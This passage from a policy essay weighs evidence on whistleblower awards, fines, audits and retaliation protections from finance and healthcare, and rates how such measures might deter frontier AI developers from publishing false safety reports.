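In the 2009 study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where False Claims Act awards are more common because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in all other industries. The difference remained after the economists controlled for other industry characteristics, but they could not assign awards at random. Healthcare fraud might also be easier for ordinary staff to notice, because many of them see both the patient and the bill.

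Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether awards prevent fraud. The SEC programme began for every company in 2011, so they couldn't compare companies with and without it. Instead, they relied on the earlier programmes of some states, which already paid whistleblowers for exposing fraud at companies in which state pension funds had invested. The new federal awards should have made less difference to those companies than to others.

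The SEC programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud by an estimated 12% to 22%. If 10% of companies had been committing fraud, 7.8% to 8.8% would still be doing so. This is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the fraud would continue.

The study's main weakness is its measure of fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* explains that the study used F-scores, which estimate from a company's published accounts how likely they are to contain a serious misstatement. A lower score could mean that managers had become more honest or that they had learned to make false accounts look normal. No comparable score exists for safety reports, so a regulator could not easily repeat the study for AI.

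Awards may also take time to work. In an earlier thesis, Lee estimated that state award laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that companies took two to three years on average to respond. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis estimated a larger deterrent effect in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. He calculated that settlements worth $1.9 billion had deterred enough overbilling to save the government nearly $19 billion. He tracked medical claims before and after each case, so he measured behaviour more directly than Berger and Lee did. But he chose successful lawsuits, which may have deterred more fraud than a typical case.

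### False tips, delays and internal channels

The usual objection to awards is that they attract people with weak or invented claims. The SEC received more than 5,200 tips in fiscal 2018, according to its *2018 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2018). In fiscal 2024, it received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 whistleblowers. Most tips earn nothing, though the 2024 figures do not give a success rate because awards are usually for tips submitted several years earlier.

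Beri and Baker reply that false tips weaken deterrence only if officials believe them. Suppose a company that lies has a 10% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, but an honest company also has a 4% chance because officials sometimes believe false accusations. Lying then adds only six percentage points to the risk, so the expected fine it adds falls from $120 million to $72 million. A careful agency can keep the honest company's risk close to zero.

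The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone has to read the tips. Few people can judge whether a virus experiment was sound, and if worthless complaints took up their time, an AI office might miss the real one. The office could ask whistleblowers to identify a specific document, test or sentence before it sends a tip to an expert.

Companies also complain that awards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*, proposed limiting False Claims Act awards to 10% for people who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. That would protect companies that investigate properly, but it would also penalise an employee who had good reason to think her manager would destroy the evidence. The SEC instead can increase an award for someone who used the internal channel. If an employee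 reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, it treats her information as submitted on the date of her internal report.

Because awards depend on a sanction, they can also encourage evaluators to let a company publish a false safety report before they act. An evaluator who persuades her company to correct a draft system card earns nothing, but she might earn millions if she waits until the company publishes it and then reports the violation. A daily fine strengthens this incentive, since each extra day could add $100,000 to $300,000 to her award.

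Scheetz and Wall gave office workers and managers descriptions of frauds above and below the minimum amount needed for an SEC whistleblower award. Knowing about the award programme appeared to make participants more inclined to delay reporting. In interviews, some were confused about whether the minimum applied to the fraud or to the penalty. The participants only said what they would do in an imagined situation, so real employees might behave differently.

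An AI award programme could reduce payments to employees who knew a draft was false and kept quiet at the time, as the SEC already can when a whistleblower unreasonably delays reporting. It could also pay a modest fixed sum for a report that leads a company to correct a draft, though officials would have to prevent employees from inserting errors so that they could be paid for reporting them.

Awards might also make people see reporting as a commercial transaction rather than a duty. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards generally made people more willing to report, but results conflicted on whether money weakens moral motives. Paying awards to people who expose serious misreporting therefore seems worth trying, once fines are large enough to fund them.

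### Rating the measures

Little of this evidence comes from the AI industry. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for the industry, and it was mainly theoretical. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss AI companies but draw their evidence about auditors from other industries. They expect some employees to tell an outside reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior managers, and others to censor themselves.

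The ratings below are therefore judgments. The column on AI lists what has happened at AI companies or under AI laws, but it doesn't measure how many false reports a law has prevented. The last column gives the main evidence from outside AI.

| Measure | Effect on detection | Cost to the liar | Protection of the employee | Observed in AI | Inferred from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Low; people who took part may keep quiet | High for a convicted individual, but convictions are unlikely | None; an employee who helped write the report may be at risk herself | No known prosecution of a frontier developer for a false safety report | Longer sentences add little when detection is unlikely (Nagin, on street crime) |
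| Regulatory investigations and fines | Medium if officials know what to ask for | Very low under SB 53; potentially high in the EU | None directly | No known fine for misreporting; California's lawsuit against OpenAI is pending | Loss of reputation can exceed the fine (Dyck and colleagues, on accounting fraud) |
| Outside audits | Medium; higher if auditors can interview staff privately | Low without a fine for what they find | Low | Illinois's first compulsory audits start in 2028 | Auditors exposed more fraud after their duties grew (Dyck and colleagues) |
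| Internal channels | Medium before publication, if someone independent investigates | Low | Low to medium, depending on anonymity | Company policies and survey answers | Companies with active hotlines face fewer lawsuits, but the hotlines may not be the cause |
| Protection from retaliation | Medium | Low alone; high if it leads to a large fine | Medium; compensation often comes late | No known judgment under SB 53 | No visible effect in the first years of Sarbanes-Oxley (Dyck and colleagues) |
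| Whistleblower awards | High with large fines; very low with small ones | Indirect, through a greater chance of sanction | Compensation only, and only if the case succeeds | No award specifically for false safety reports in SB 53 or the federal whistleblower bill | A 12% to 22% lower probability of accounting fraud (Berger and Lee) |
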